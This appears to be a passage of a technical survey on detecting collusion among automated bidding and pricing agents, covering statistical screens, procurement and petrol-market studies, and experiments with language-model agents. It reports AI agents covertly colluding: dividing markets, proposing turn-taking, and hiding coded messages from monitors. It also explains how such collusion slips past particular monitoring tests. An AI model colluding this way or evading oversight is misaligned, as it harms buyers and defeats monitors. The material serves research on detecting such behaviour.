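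Take two bidders, each of which bids anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood. If they bid independently, the highest bid averages 2/3. If they always make the same bid, it averages 1/2. The reason is that the higher of two bids equals their average plus half the gap between them:

max(b₁, b₂) = (b₁ + b₂)/2 + |b₁ − b₂|/2.

The expected average depends only on how often each agent makes each bid, so it stays at 1/2. The gap between the bids averages 1/3 for independent bidders and zero for bidders that move together. If one bidder bids high whenever the other bids low, the gap averages 1/2 and the seller receives 3/4. These colluders would therefore pay more if they took turns bidding aggressively. In a task market the lowest bid wins, so moving together raises what the buyer pays, as in the earlier example with bids of $3 and $6.

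A test of one bidder's history flags these colluders only as often as it flags honest bidders. A longer record does not help, because a colluder's whole history has the same probability distribution as an honest bidder's. The paper's simulations confirm this for several single-bidder tests, while a test that compared the two bidders easily detected the coupling between their bids.

The proof requires the common influence on the agents to change independently from one round to the next. If it persists, each agent's own bids become correlated over time. With a persistence of 0.5, the unexplained parts of an agent's consecutive bids have a correlation of 0.40, which a test of that one agent's history can detect.

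*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* overstates this gap by attributing it to all the empirical methods its researchers know of. Calvano and colleagues, for example, force one agent to cut its price and examine how its rival responds. The collusion also lowers the average winning bid. A monitor that knows how often each agent makes each bid can calculate that the highest bid should average 2/3 if the agents bid independently, and then observe that it averages 1/2. That comparison is itself a test of dependence, so the monitor still has to rule out common causes.

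The colluders do not always gain what the seller loses. When other bidders are present, colluders that move together win less often. In one example with an outsider that always bids 0.9, coupling cut the colluders' profit almost in half. When the outsiders' bids also varied unpredictably, the colluders gained in every configuration tested. The same simulations suggest that checking each agent's regret would not single out these colluders either.

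### Do copies of a language model move together?

Bids from agents built on the same language model could become dependent without the agents planning it, because they may respond to the same information with the same quirks. To measure this, *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* ran 20 models from 19 developers under three prompts each, which gave 60 agents. Every agent bid on the same simulated orders for 200 rounds at each of five sampling temperatures. The paper then compared the 60 pairs of agents that shared a model with the 1,710 pairs that did not.

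Agents could see six features of each order, including its size and urgency. The first results column below shows the residual correlation when the monitor accounts for only two of these features. The other two columns use a regression with all six features and their interactions, tested on rounds it was not fitted to.

| Temperature | Same model, two features | Same model, all six | Different models, all six |
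|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.147 | +0.070 | +0.006 |
| 0.3 | +0.110 | +0.053 | +0.0001 |
| 0.6 | +0.066 | +0.009 | +0.002 |
| 1.0 | +0.028 | −0.008 | +0.001 |
| 1.4 | +0.028 | −0.004 | −0.001 |

At a temperature of 0.3, the bids of two agents with the same model had a residual correlation of +0.053 (95% confidence interval 0.030 to 0.078). Bids from agents with different models had almost none. About half of the same-model correlation in the two-feature column disappears under the stricter regression, so a monitor with incomplete data would overstate the dependence between bids.

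The correlation falls as temperature rises, because each agent's bids become more random. This trend is statistically significant across all the pairs (p = 0.002), but under the stricter regression, the confidence interval excludes zero only at a temperature of 0.3. The average also combines developers with very different correlations, ranging from −0.05 to +0.17.

A correlation of 0.053 is small. If two bids have the same explained part and normally distributed unexplained parts, the amount by which the highest bid exceeds a typical one is proportional to √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation. The seller would lose less than 3% of that amount at 0.053, compared with 29% at a correlation of 0.5. Detecting a correlation of 0.053 in a single pair with 80% power would also take about 2,800 rounds, even if every honest pair were independent.

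The experiment shows that a shared model can link agents' bids, but it doesn't show that the link would do much harm. Many of the models were small, and some, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, date from 2024. The agents had no history of each other's bids to learn from, so the link could be stronger among agents that also adapt to each other. The researchers suggest that regulators could require a higher temperature, but this would make the bids noisier. The spread of bids grew from 10.1 at the lowest temperature in the experiment to 18.1 at the highest.

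### A detection floor that more data does not lower

In real markets, honest agents' bids are not fully independent. To measure how correlated they are, *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* analysed 77,684 bids made by 39 bidders over 24 days in an auction on the Ethereum blockchain. The bidders are specialised firms called builders, which assemble blocks of transactions and bid to have theirs added to the blockchain next. Public information left about 45% of the variation between bidders unexplained.

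If all honest pairs were independent, a monitor could detect a residual correlation of about 0.03 after 20,000 rounds, even if it tested every pair. In the Ethereum data, 5% of pairs had a correlation above 0.9. Many of these pairs belonged to one operator that ran several bidding identities, which is lawful. After the researchers removed the pairs they could identify as sharing an operator, the 95th percentile of the correlations was still +0.81. It fell to +0.50 when they also removed pairs that submitted bids at nearly the same time, which they assumed shared infrastructure.

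To flag no more than 5% of honest pairs, a screen must set its threshold at the 95th percentile of their correlations, which here is between +0.50 and +0.81. Collecting more data does not lower this threshold, because a longer record measures each pair's correlation more precisely but does not change the true correlation. In a test on 55 pairs with long records, increasing the number of rounds from 100 to 3,000 reduced the correlation that chance alone would produce in 5% of pairs from 0.15 to 0.03. The observed 95th percentile fell only from 0.91 to 0.89.

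Removing more common patterns did not solve the problem. Removing the five strongest, which accounted for 86% of the variation, still left the 95th percentile above 0.8 and doubled the correlations produced by chance.

This floor may be too high or too low. The researchers call the pairs "lawful-or-unattributed" because nobody has established that all of them are honest, and any undetected colluders among them would push the threshold up. The timing filter may have the opposite effect. Some bidders that submit at the same moment may be genuine competitors, and removing them would make the lower figure of +0.50 too low.

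The floor also depends on what the monitor can see. Builders compete to package many of the same pending transactions, so part of their unexplained correlation may come from information that they share and the monitor lacks. In the language-model experiment, where the monitor saw everything the agents saw, pairs with different models had almost no residual correlation. A platform that knows every detail of the tasks it hosts might therefore face a much lower floor than an outside observer of Ethereum. But block builders do not run language models, and the researchers acknowledge that they connect the two halves of their study by argument alone.

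### Counting independent decision-makers

Because lawful operators with several identities leave the same pattern as colluders, *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* recommends asking how many independent decision-makers a market contains. The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the bidders' shares. It is 1 for a monopoly and 1/n for n bidders of equal size. The paper bases each bidder's share on how often that bidder held the highest bid during a single day.

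| How bidders are grouped | Units | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal-sized bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each identity separately | 40 | 0.066 | 15.3 |
| By known operator | 23 | 0.228 | 4.4 |
| By known operator and similar bidding | 20 | 0.278 | 3.6 |

A market that appears to have 15 equal-sized competitors may really have about four, because some agents share an operator. Correlation between agents' bids can help identify these agents, though it cannot prove collusion. A correlation threshold of 0.80 identified 96% of the pairs known to share an operator and flagged about 5% of the other pairs. The known pairs came from only six operators, so accuracy elsewhere could be quite different.

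Grouping bidders by correlation alone was unreliable. At a threshold of 0.90, it split one operator's five identities and merged two separate operators that together held 17.5% of the highest bids. The researchers therefore recommend combining correlation with ownership records, but their own records covered 24 of 48 builders and identified a builder only if it had won a block.

The battery study supports counting by software provider as well as by owner. In New South Wales, provider shares gave a Herfindahl index of 0.46, equivalent to about two equal-sized providers, and Eschenbaum found restraint only where a provider's local share was large. Counting by owner alone would have treated those batteries as independent competitors. For language models, correlation would probably not reveal that firms share a model. Two firms whose agents share a model and have a correlation of 0.053 would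 count as separate at any of these thresholds, so the monitor would have to ask which model each firm uses.

A monitor can count the independent decision-makers to see how few would have to coordinate. The count is most useful for deciding where to look more closely. A high count does not show that prices are competitive, since independent agents can still learn to charge high prices.

### Comparing a partner with an outsider

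When agents can exchange messages, a monitor can also test whether an agent's response depends on a message's wording. Two agents might share a code that makes an instruction look like an ordinary remark. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) proposes rewriting a message without changing its meaning and comparing how a suspected partner and an outsider respond. The outsider is a fresh copy of the partner's model, with the same role and public history but without the partner's private instructions and notes. If the message is coded, rewording it should change the partner's response but not the outsider's.

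The monitor records how often an agent lowers, holds, raises or withdraws its price after each version. It measures the change as

½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|,

where p(a) and q(a) are the shares of action a after the original and the reworded message. If the partner holds its price 90% of the time after the original and 30% after the new version, and otherwise lowers it, the change is 0.6. The monitor subtracts the change that random variation alone would produce, then subtracts the outsider's result from the partner's.

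Denamganaï tested the measure in a simulated double auction with three sellers and three buyers, using ten markets per condition. When two sellers used a code in the first letter of their messages, the score was 0.59 (95% interval 0.41 to 0.75). It was about as high when the sender also stated an intention openly, even if the statement contradicted the code. In the three conditions without a code, scores were between −0.10 and −0.01.

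A language model that only read messages did much worse. Given one seller's messages, it reported no collusion in any of the 50 markets. Given all the sellers' messages, it flagged nine of the ten markets where no seller was told to collude, but only six of the ten where two sellers used the code alone. Some of those nine flags may have been correct, because the sellers in those markets talked openly about price floors, and agents with a chat channel often fix prices unprompted.

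The partner-outsider measure detects private codes, not collusion in general. The score was close to zero when two sellers shared a reward for their joint profit but used no code. The measure would also miss codes that depend on what a message says, since rewording keeps the meaning, and codes that both copies of the model already know from training. The test used one model, a scripted sender and a code that the researchers supplied, so it is unclear how well the measure would find codes that agents develop themselves. A monitor needs the agents' full prompts and the ability to replay them, which a platform might have but an outside authority usually would not.

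## Taking turns and dividing the market

The dependence between agents' bids can follow a schedule. Researchers call several such arrangements rotation, and each leaves a different trace. In turn-taking, agents alternate in winning the same kind of task. In market division, each agent keeps to its own products, customers or territory. In strategy switching, agents simultaneously change how they bid, for instance from high prices to low ones and back.

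### Why waiting is harder than sharing

Suppose the two agents in the task market take turns, so that in each round one bids $6 and the other declines. The winner earns $5 and the other agent earns nothing, so each averages $2.50 a round, the same as if both always bid $6. They could arrange this without messages, for example if each followed the rule "bid $6 unless I won the last task". Both would bid $6 in the first round, and whichever agent won the tie would decline the next task.

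Like the earlier agent that alternated between $3 and $6, each agent has an entropy of 1 bit and an entropy rate of zero. The mutual information between their actions is also 1 bit, since either agent's action reveals the other's.

The agent whose turn it is to decline has the most to gain from cheating. If it waits, it earns $5 in the next round and in every second round after that, worth 5δ/(1 − δ²) in total. If it bids $4 instead, it earns $3 now and, under a grim trigger, $1 in every later round. It waits if

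5δ/(1 − δ²) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ), that is, when 2δ² + 4δ − 3 ≥ 0.

Taking turns requires a discount factor of at least 0.58, compared with 0.25 when both agents bid $6 in every round. Longer turns require more patient agents, so the minimum would rise to 0.69 if each agent won two tasks in a row before handing over.

Dividing the market falls in between. Suppose two buyers each offer one task per round, and each agent bids $6 to a different buyer and declines the other buyer's task. Each agent then earns $5 a round. If an agent also bid $4 for its rival's task, it would earn $8 once and then $2 a round, so the arrangement holds when δ is at least 0.50. The entropy and mutual information in the table are calculated separately for each buyer.

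| Arrangement | Average profit per task, each agent | Entropy | Entropy rate | Mutual information | Minimum δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always bid $6 | $2.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Take turns | $2.50 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | 0.58 |
| One buyer each | $2.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

A test for dependence detects agents that take turns but misses agents that divide the buyers, because those agents' bids never vary. It can also miss the turn-takers if the monitor carelessly treats whether a round is odd or even as public information and conditions on it. Both agents' actions are then fully predictable, so the conditional mutual information is zero.

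### Recent winners and busy bidders

The simplest test for turn-taking measures how often the winner of one task loses the next. This should happen about half the time between two evenly matched competitors and every time between strict turn-takers. Two honest, evenly matched agents have a 1 in 512 chance of alternating perfectly for ten rounds, so a monitor watching 1,000 such pairs should find about two that do so by chance.

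A bigger problem is that competing firms also lose after a win if they are still busy with the work. Suppose each task in the task market keeps the winning agent occupied for the following round as well. The winner cannot bid in that round, so its rival is unopposed and does best by bidding $6. In the next round they swap places. After the first round, these competitors produce exactly the same price trace as the colluders who take turns.

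A monitor can try to remove this effect by predicting each firm's chance of winning from its costs, distance from the work and backlog of unfinished jobs, then checking whether a recent win lowers that chance further. But a firm's backlog consists mostly of its recent wins, so the monitor may not be able to separate the two. In *Regulating Collusion*, a review of how authorities detect and prosecute collusion, Chassang and Ortner (2022) say one reason a competing firm may not choose the bid that is best for a single round is that its costs rise with its backlog.

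### Comparing firms that almost tied

Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion*, get around this problem by looking only at auctions where the winning and losing bids were very close. Across all auctions, winners should have smaller backlogs than losers, because a firm with spare capacity can bid lower. But when two competitors' bids are nearly equal, a tiny difference that neither could foresee decides the winner, so narrow winners and losers should have the same average backlog.

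For example, suppose a free firm's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between $95,000 and $105,000, and a busy firm's anywhere between $98,000 and $108,000. The free firm wins about 75% of all auctions. Among auctions decided by less than $500, it wins only about 52%, and this share approaches half as the margin shrinks.

Now suppose the two firms collude. The free firm bids $100,000 and the busy one bids $100,400 to make the auction look contested. The free firm wins all of these close auctions, so the difference in backlog between winners and losers does not shrink as the margin narrows. The same comparison works for market division if the monitor replaces backlog with incumbency. An incumbent may have lower costs and win most auctions, but it should not win nearly all the close ones if the firms are competing.

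Kawai and colleagues applied the tests to municipal procurement auctions in Japan and to auctions for supplying milk to schools in Ohio, where two dairies confessed in 1993 to rigging bids with a third. Chassang and Ortner, who also worked on this method, call such tests safe because a firm that is competing passes with a probability that approaches 1 as data accumulate, whatever its costs. This guarantee depends on their definition of competition, which allows a firm's future profit to depend on its current bid, but only smoothly. The definition therefore excludes a price war triggered by a tiny undercut.

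The logic also requires that firms bid without seeing each other's offers. In an open task market, an agent that isn't colluding can see a rival's $5.00 bid, offer $4.99, and lawfully win nearly every close contest. And when agents bid in whole dollars, their bids will rarely be close without being exactly tied.

### The gap above the winning bid

Collusion can also produce unusually few bids close to the winning one. If a cartel has chosen its winner, the other members may bid well above the winner's price so that nobody undercuts it by accident. *Deep learning for detecting bid rigging* (2021) reports that in Swiss bid-rigging cases the difference between the two lowest bids grew, while the differences among the losing bids shrank. For instance, colluders might bid 100, 104, 104.5 and 105, and competitors 100, 101, 106 and 112.

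The colluding bids in this example are closer together overall, with a coefficient of variation of about 2% against 5%, even though the gap next to the winner is four times as large. A monitor that uses only the variance screens described earlier would miss this gap, because they measure overall spread.

Missing bids are suspicious because the winner appears to be giving up money. Suppose a firm wins at $100,000 on jobs that cost it $90,000, and no rival ever bids between $100,000 and $102,000. The firm could bid $101,900, win just as often, and earn 19% more profit. A firm that cared only about its own profit in each auction would raise its bid. Chassang and Ortner describe a test based on this reasoning that estimates how often a firm would have won at other bids.

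They also warn that failing such a test does not prove collusion, because a firm may misjudge its rivals or make mistakes. This warning applies especially to learning agents that have never tried the better bid. Failure also does not prove collusion when agents must choose from a short list of prices. In the task market, an agent that wins with a bid of $4 against $6 cannot raise its bid slightly, because $5 is not an option. Language-model agents may create similar gaps themselves, since some favour round numbers.

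Still, similar screens have found a real cartel. *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (2020) describes how Imhof and colleagues uncovered one in the See-Gaster region of Switzerland by combining several tests that reinforced each other. *Deep learning for detecting bid rigging* instead rescales the bids in each tender to run from 0 to 1, turns firms' bidding patterns into images and trains a neural network to recognise the collusive ones. This approach needs examples of known collusion to learn from, and it would fail if a cartel bid the way competing firms do.

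### Who loses to whom

Many procurement records omit the losing bids but name the bidders. From these, a monitor can still draw a network of which firms bid against each other and which ones win. In *Recurrent losers*, Villamil and Kertész (2026) looked for cover bidding, in which firms submit bids that are meant to lose. In the task market, the waiting agent could bid $7, which the buyer would never accept, and the task would appear to have two bidders. The study covered 200,065 public works contracts that district offices in the Philippines awarded between 2017 and 2025.

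They treated each office during each three-year congressional term as a separate market. For every pair of firms that met in at least three tenders, they checked whether one won unusually often when the other took part. Their comparison assumes that every bidder in a tender has an equal chance of winning. If two firms meet in six tenders with four bidders each, the probability that a given one of them wins at least five is 19 in 4,096, or about 0.5%. If only those two firms bid each time, the probability is about 11%, so the same record would not be unusual.

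After correcting for the number of pairs tested, Villamil and Kertész found 8,728 such relationships, spread over 407 of the 564 markets. Because the relationships were so widespread, Villamil and Kertész ranked offices by tender exposure, the share of contested tenders that involve at least one of these pairs. Two of the three offices that investigators had referred for bid rigging were among the twelve with the highest exposure in 2023–2025. A random ranking of the roughly 188 offices would place at least two of the three in the top twelve only about 1% of the time, though three cases is a very small sample.

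The correction is meant to keep false discoveries to 5%, but a discovery counts as false only if the two firms had equal chances of winning. An honest firm with much lower costs than its rivals would beat them repeatedly and acquire a link from each one, and those links would not count as false. Villamil and Kertész acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish a cost advantage from collusion.

It would also miss both schemes in the table above. Agents that take turns declining never bid for the same task, so there are no results between them to test. If the agents take turns submitting cover bids instead, each beats the other half the time, as evenly matched competitors would.

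A colluder that always loses needs some reason to cooperate. Villamil and Kertész mention side payments, subcontracts and common ownership as possible reasons. Tacit colluders that don't exchange messages have no obvious way to arrange payments, so they would more likely repay each other with future wins. If one software agent keeps losing to another, a monitor should first check whether they share an owner.

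Wachs and Kertész (2019), in *A network approach to cartel detection in public auction markets*, instead looked for groups of firms that were well placed to collude. They linked firms that bid for the same contracts, with stronger links for firms that met more often, and scored each group on two properties. Coherence is the geometric mean of the link strengths divided by their arithmetic mean. It equals 1 if all pairs meet equally often, but 0.30 for three firms with link strengths of 28, 1 and 1. Exclusivity is the share of the firms' total link strength that comes from links within the group.

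In the Ohio milk data, the method identified the cartel as a group in every year from 1981 to 1990, with high scores on both measures. Wachs and Kertész then applied it to nearly 150,000 contracts in the Republic of Georgia. Where a high-scoring group's members were the only bidders, contracts cost 93.8% of the maximum price the buyer had set, compared with 91.4% for other groups. Members of high-scoring groups were also about half as likely to file legal protests against each other's wins (13% versus 24%).

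Georgia had no confirmed procurement cartels, so these differences cannot show how many of the suspicious groups were colluding. Three specialised firms in a remote district would also meet often and rarely face outsiders, and limited competition alone could explain their higher prices. The measures are most useful for finding markets where collusion would be easy to sustain.

### Language models that divide a market

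Firms may divide a territory for an innocent reason, such as the cost of transport. The Ohio cartel's bids revealed collusion because its members often bid less for schools that were farther from their dairies, according to earlier research that Wachs and Kertész recount. In experiments with software agents, researchers know the costs, so they can compare the observed division with the one competition would produce.

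In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024), two copies of the same language model ran rival firms that sold two products. Each firm chose how much of each product to make, and the price of each product was $100 minus half the total quantity made. In the main setting, each firm could make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and the cheaper product was different for each firm. The agents could not communicate. They played for 50 rounds, saw up to 15 rounds of history and kept notes between rounds.

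In a representative run with GPT-4.1, the Herfindahl index of market concentration reached 1 for each of the two products, meaning that each firm had one product to itself. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they paid, was about 27% below its competitive level.

Competition alone would produce some specialisation here, because each firm has one product that is cheaper for it to supply. Lin and colleagues' demand formula implies that a competing firm would supply about 64% of that product, not all of it. The agents also split the market when the two costs were $49 and $50, a difference far too small to explain complete division.

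The agents stayed out of markets they had left, even though returning would have raised their profits in the short run. When each firm acts as a monopolist in the product it can make at lower cost, it makes 60 units and earns $1,800 a round. Adding 20 units of the other product would earn it another $200 a round until the rival reacted. The threat of a return to competition would deter a firm from doing this if its discount factor were at least 0.36.

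Lin and colleagues infer that the agents feared retaliation. This inference has some support, because the researchers urged agents in their instructions to test changes of 15 to 20 units, which would have revealed the gain. But they also suggested in the same instructions that making very little of a product, "or even none", might be justified, which may have nudged agents towards leaving a market. One Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent considered re-entering a market it had left. The researchers did not force any agent to re-enter to see whether its rival would retaliate.

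Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, built on this experiment with newer models and measures that allow for competitive specialisation. They calculate

excess = (observed value − competitive value) / competitive value

for two quantities: the Herfindahl index of each product, and the coefficient of variation of each firm's output across products. They call an outcome severe if the excess is above 0.80 for concentration or 1.50 for specialisation, or if both exceed somewhat lower limits. Without any rules against collusion, 50% of 90 runs were severe. A written prohibition reduced this only to 44%. A program that monitored the market and imposed warnings, fines and suspensions reduced it to 5.6%.

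These measures show how firms split production, not what buyers pay. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues mention that agents in the original experiments often made about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. The table compares that pattern with competition and complete division, using the main demand and cost figures and assuming that each firm concentrates on its cheaper product to the same degree.

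| Outcome | Price | Profit per firm | Concentration excess | Specialisation excess | Consumer surplus relative to competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | $63.33 | $1,444 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Complete division, 60 units each | $70.00 | $1,800 | 0.86 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| 80 units of one product, 5 of the other | $57.50 | $1,438 | 0.66 | 2.24 | 1.34 |

These measures class the 80-and-5 pattern as severe collusion, even though buyers pay less than they would under competition and the firms earn slightly less too. A monitor that uses them should also check prices. The specialisation measure is undefined when both products cost the same to make, because competitors then produce equal amounts of each and the formula divides by zero.

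The enforcement program's success also calls for caution, because the program penalised firms partly for high concentration and specialisation, the same measures that define severe collusion. Agents may have learned to keep those measures low without competing harder on price. Profits also fell, but partly because of fines.

### Agreed turns

Some language-model agents have openly proposed taking turns. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes in more detail the chat-channel auctions in which one seller suggested that everyone ask for 63. Each auction had three buyers, three sellers and eight rounds. A GPT-4o seller proposed that it ask for 70 while its partner asked for 71, and that the partner win the next round. Grok 4 and o4-mini agents proposed similar schemes.

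These are explicit agreements, and the account does not report how often agents suggested turns or kept to them. The language model o3, which was also one of the models tested, rated the game logs for anticompetitive conduct of any kind. The share of games scoring at least 7 out of 10 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4, but a score for general misconduct is weak evidence of rotation. In any case, eight rounds would give three sellers fewer than three turns each on average.

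### Strategies that change together

Agents can also coordinate when they change their behaviour. Two agents might bid $6 for 100 rounds, bid $3 for 20 so that they appear to compete, and then go back to $6. The buyer would pay $5.50 on average. To detect the switches, a monitor can compare how often an agent makes each bid in one stretch of rounds, or window, with how often it does so in another. Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the difference. If p(x) and q(x) are the shares of bid x in the two windows and m(x) is their average, then

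JSD = ½ Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/m(x)] + ½ Σ q(x) log₂ [q(x)/m(x)].

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between an agent's bids in two windows is zero if each bid makes up the same share of both windows, and 1 bit if the windows have no bid in common. If an agent bids $6 90% of the time and $3 otherwise in one window, then reverses these shares in the next, the divergence is 0.53 bits.

The score depends heavily on how long the windows are and where they start. Agents that alternate between bidding and declining every round bid in exactly half the rounds of any window with an even number of rounds, so their score is zero. If they swap every 50 rounds, two consecutive 50-round windows that line up with the swaps give a score of 1 bit, but windows that start halfway through a turn give zero. Trying several lengths and starting points helps, but it also creates more chances for a false alarm.

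Theory gives some reason to expect such changes. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) proves that an agent whose punishments deter a rival must choose its actions with different frequencies when it cooperates and when it punishes. The minimum difference depends on the discount factor. But if no agent undercuts, the punishment never appears in the price trace, and the divergence between any two windows may be zero.

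Chance also creates differences between windows. If an agent uses k prices and its behaviour doesn't change, the divergence between two windows of N rounds averages approximately (k − 1)/(4N ln 2) bits, or 0.10 bits with 15 prices and 50 rounds. *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions* (2026), a study of simulated financial markets, sets a noise threshold by sampling each agent's choice 50 times, splitting the samples randomly into halves 100 times and taking the 95th percentile of the divergence between halves. This method suits repeated queries to an agent in a fixed situation. In a price trace, consecutive bids tend to resemble each other, so real windows would differ more than random halves and the threshold would be too low.

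*Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) uses the same formula to measure the gap between the competitive or cooperative stance that a language-model agent expresses and the one its prices reveal. A round counts as competitive if the agent prices clearly below its rival's previous price, and as cooperative if it prices clearly above it. A monitor could also track these categories over time. Once prices had settled, a cost change that moved both sellers' prices would then not look like a change of strategy.

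*Beyond Reward Suppression* (Liu, 2026) compares time windows of messages rather than bids. Two agents learned to play a version of the prisoner's dilemma while sending each other symbols from a fixed set. Liu's monitor measured how much the frequency of each symbol changed between windows. Liu treated a sudden rise in this divergence as a sign that the agents were changing a private code. When divergence fell below half its average over the first 50 rounds, Liu assumed that a stable code had formed, and monitoring increased.

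Liu notes that agents can evade the measure by swapping the meanings of two symbols that they use equally often, or by changing their code too slowly for the window to register. Bidders could similarly swap roles within a window or drift gradually to new prices. Liu combined divergence with other signals and with penalties during training, so the experiment does not show how well divergence works alone. Under the full system, outside observers predicted one agent's action from the other's symbols with 94% accuracy, up from 86%, but the agents' joint reward did not change significantly.

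If both agents' divergence peaks in the same rounds, that is stronger evidence of collusion than either peak alone, but it can still have lawful explanations. A change in costs, a busy week or an update to software that both firms use could make the agents switch together without colluding. The monitor should therefore compare windows with similar costs and demand, and check whether the switches continue when neither has changed.

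## Following behaviour over time

Comparing two windows can show that an agent's bids have changed, but a monitor also needs to know when the change began and whether it looks like the start of collusion. A snapshot taken at the wrong time can miss collusion. According to Luo and colleagues, Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners took around 1.5 million rounds to reach collusion. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a study of German petrol stations, note that the Q-learners' profits hardly changed for the first 500,000 rounds. At one round a minute, a monitor could watch them for almost a year without seeing profits rise.

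Experiments often leave this path out of their results. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, for example, took every measurement after learning had stopped.

### Phases in a price trace

| Phase | What the price trace shows | Innocent pattern that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Scattered prices that vary less as exploration fades | A new seller trying out prices |
| Gradual rise | Small increases, with sellers' prices staying close together | Rising costs or demand |
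| Price war | One seller cuts sharply and its rivals follow almost at once | A fall in costs |
| Recovery | Prices climb back over several rounds | Costs returning to normal |

Human cartels have also raised prices slowly. Assad and colleagues cite research showing that vitamin cartels in the 1990s took several years to raise their prices, and that a Canadian bread cartel also took a long time to adjust. A monitor that compares each month only with the previous one could miss such a rise.

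How prices fall and recover can help distinguish a price war from ordinary undercutting. When Calvano and colleagues forced a price cut, prices fell quickly and then took several rounds to recover. Petrol prices often do the opposite. *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation* (2026) cites a 2007 study by Noel that found many small cuts followed by one large increase. That pattern does not prove competition, because the same paper cites evidence from Italy that rare, large price changes can help petrol sellers coordinate.

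The record also has to start early enough to include the price cut that sets off a grim trigger, because the agents look competitive afterwards.

### Looking back for a break

A structural-break test asks whether one average describes the whole record or whether two averages, one before some date and one after, fit much better. For a record of N weeks and a possible break after week τ, the test statistic is

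F(τ) = [S − S(τ)] / [S(τ) / (N − 2)].

S is the sum of squared differences between the weekly values and their overall average. S(τ) is the same sum, except that each value is compared with the average of its own part of the record.

For example, the average winning bid in each of ten weeks might be $3.00, $3.20, $2.90, $3.10, $2.80, $4.00, $4.20, $3.90, $4.10 and $3.80. With a single average of $3.50 for all ten weeks, S is 2.70. With separate averages of $3 for the first five weeks and $4 for the last five, S(5) is 0.20, so F(5) is (2.70 − 0.20)/(0.20/8), or 100.

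A monitor rarely knows the date of a change in advance. The Quandt likelihood ratio (QLR) test calculates the F statistic for every date except those near the ends of the record, and uses the highest value. Searching many dates makes a high value more likely by chance, so the test needs a higher cutoff. In a long record with independent errors, the 5% cutoff is about 3.8 for a known date and about 8.7 for a search that skips the first and last 15% of the record.

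Prices in neighbouring weeks are usually similar, which inflates F unless the monitor corrects for it. Gradual changes are also hard to date. If the winning bid climbs steadily throughout the record, the best single split is at the midpoint, long after the rise began.

### German petrol stations

Assad and colleagues used break tests to find out which German petrol stations had adopted pricing algorithms. Trade publications reported that the software became widely available in 2017, but nobody published a list of users. German stations must report every price change within a minute, which gave the researchers detailed records for 16,027 stations from 2016 to 2018.

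For each station, they ran QLR tests on the number of price changes a day, their average size, and how quickly the station responded to a rival. Stations with a break in the number of price changes went from about 6 a day to 9, on average. At stations with a break in response time, it fell from 64 minutes to 54.

A break in one measure was weak evidence of adoption, because 82% of stations had at least one. Assad and colleagues therefore counted a station as an adopter only if its strongest breaks in at least two measures came within four weeks of each other. They classified 3,323 stations, about 21%, as adopters.

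Some of these may be coincidences. If a station had three breaks at unrelated times during the three years, two of them would fall within four weeks of each other about 15% of the time. The dates are better evidence, because more than half of the adopters' average break dates fell in spring or summer 2017, whereas an even spread over the three years would put about a sixth there.

Assad and colleagues then compared margins in markets with two stations. The table gives the estimated change in the average margin, in cents per litre, relative to markets where neither station adopted. Those markets had an average margin of 8.4 cents. Standard errors are in brackets.

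| Time since adoption | One station adopted | Both stations adopted |
|---|---|---|
| First six months | 0.0 (0.1) | +0.6 (0.4) |
| Seven to twelve months | +0.1 (0.1) | +1.2 (0.6) |
| A year or more | −0.1 (0.3) | +3.9 (1.8) |
| Whole period, estimated separately | −0.8 (0.8) | +3.2 (1.2) |

Margins did not change significantly when only one of the two stations adopted automated pricing. When both did, margins rose by 3.2 cents, or about 38%, mostly after the first year. Only about 100 markets ever had two adopters, and fewer had them for more than a year, so the size of the late increase is uncertain.

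The estimates also depend on correcting for which stations chose to adopt. Adopters tended to be in denser areas with more competitors, and a simple comparison across all stations showed almost no effect on margins. Assad and colleagues instead predicted each station's adoption from the share of other stations in its brand that had adopted. This works if a brand's decisions affect a station's margins only by making that station more likely to adopt.

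Pricing behaviour changed in a way that fits tacit collusion. When both stations had adopted automated pricing, the chance that one followed the other's price cut within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points, with no similar change after price increases. The station that usually charged more also became less likely to undercut its rival. The estimated drop of 13 percentage points is impossible from a starting level of about 10%, so only its direction is informative.

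Assad and colleagues argue that the delay before margins rose suggests the algorithms learned to collude, because algorithms that had simply failed to learn to compete would have raised margins at once. But Douglas and colleagues' bandit learners could also compete at first and charge high prices later, without any threat of punishment, so the delay alone doesn't settle the question. The quick responses to price cuts are stronger evidence of deterrence.

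The details have changed between versions of the study. In a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Clark and Ershov (2023) describe four measures, including responses to oil-price and weather shocks but not the size of price changes. They report that margins rose by almost 40% in markets with two or three stations where all of them adopted algorithmic pricing. MSI (2024), a marketing research institute, gives 30% in its announcement of a talk by Ershov. In the final article, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) still report the central finding that margins in these small markets rose only if every station adopted.

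The break tests detected a change in how stations set prices, not collusion itself. Such a break could still give a monitor early warning, since the main increase in margins came about a year later. But Assad and colleagues found the breaks in a completed record, and they already knew roughly when the software had arrived.

### A running alarm

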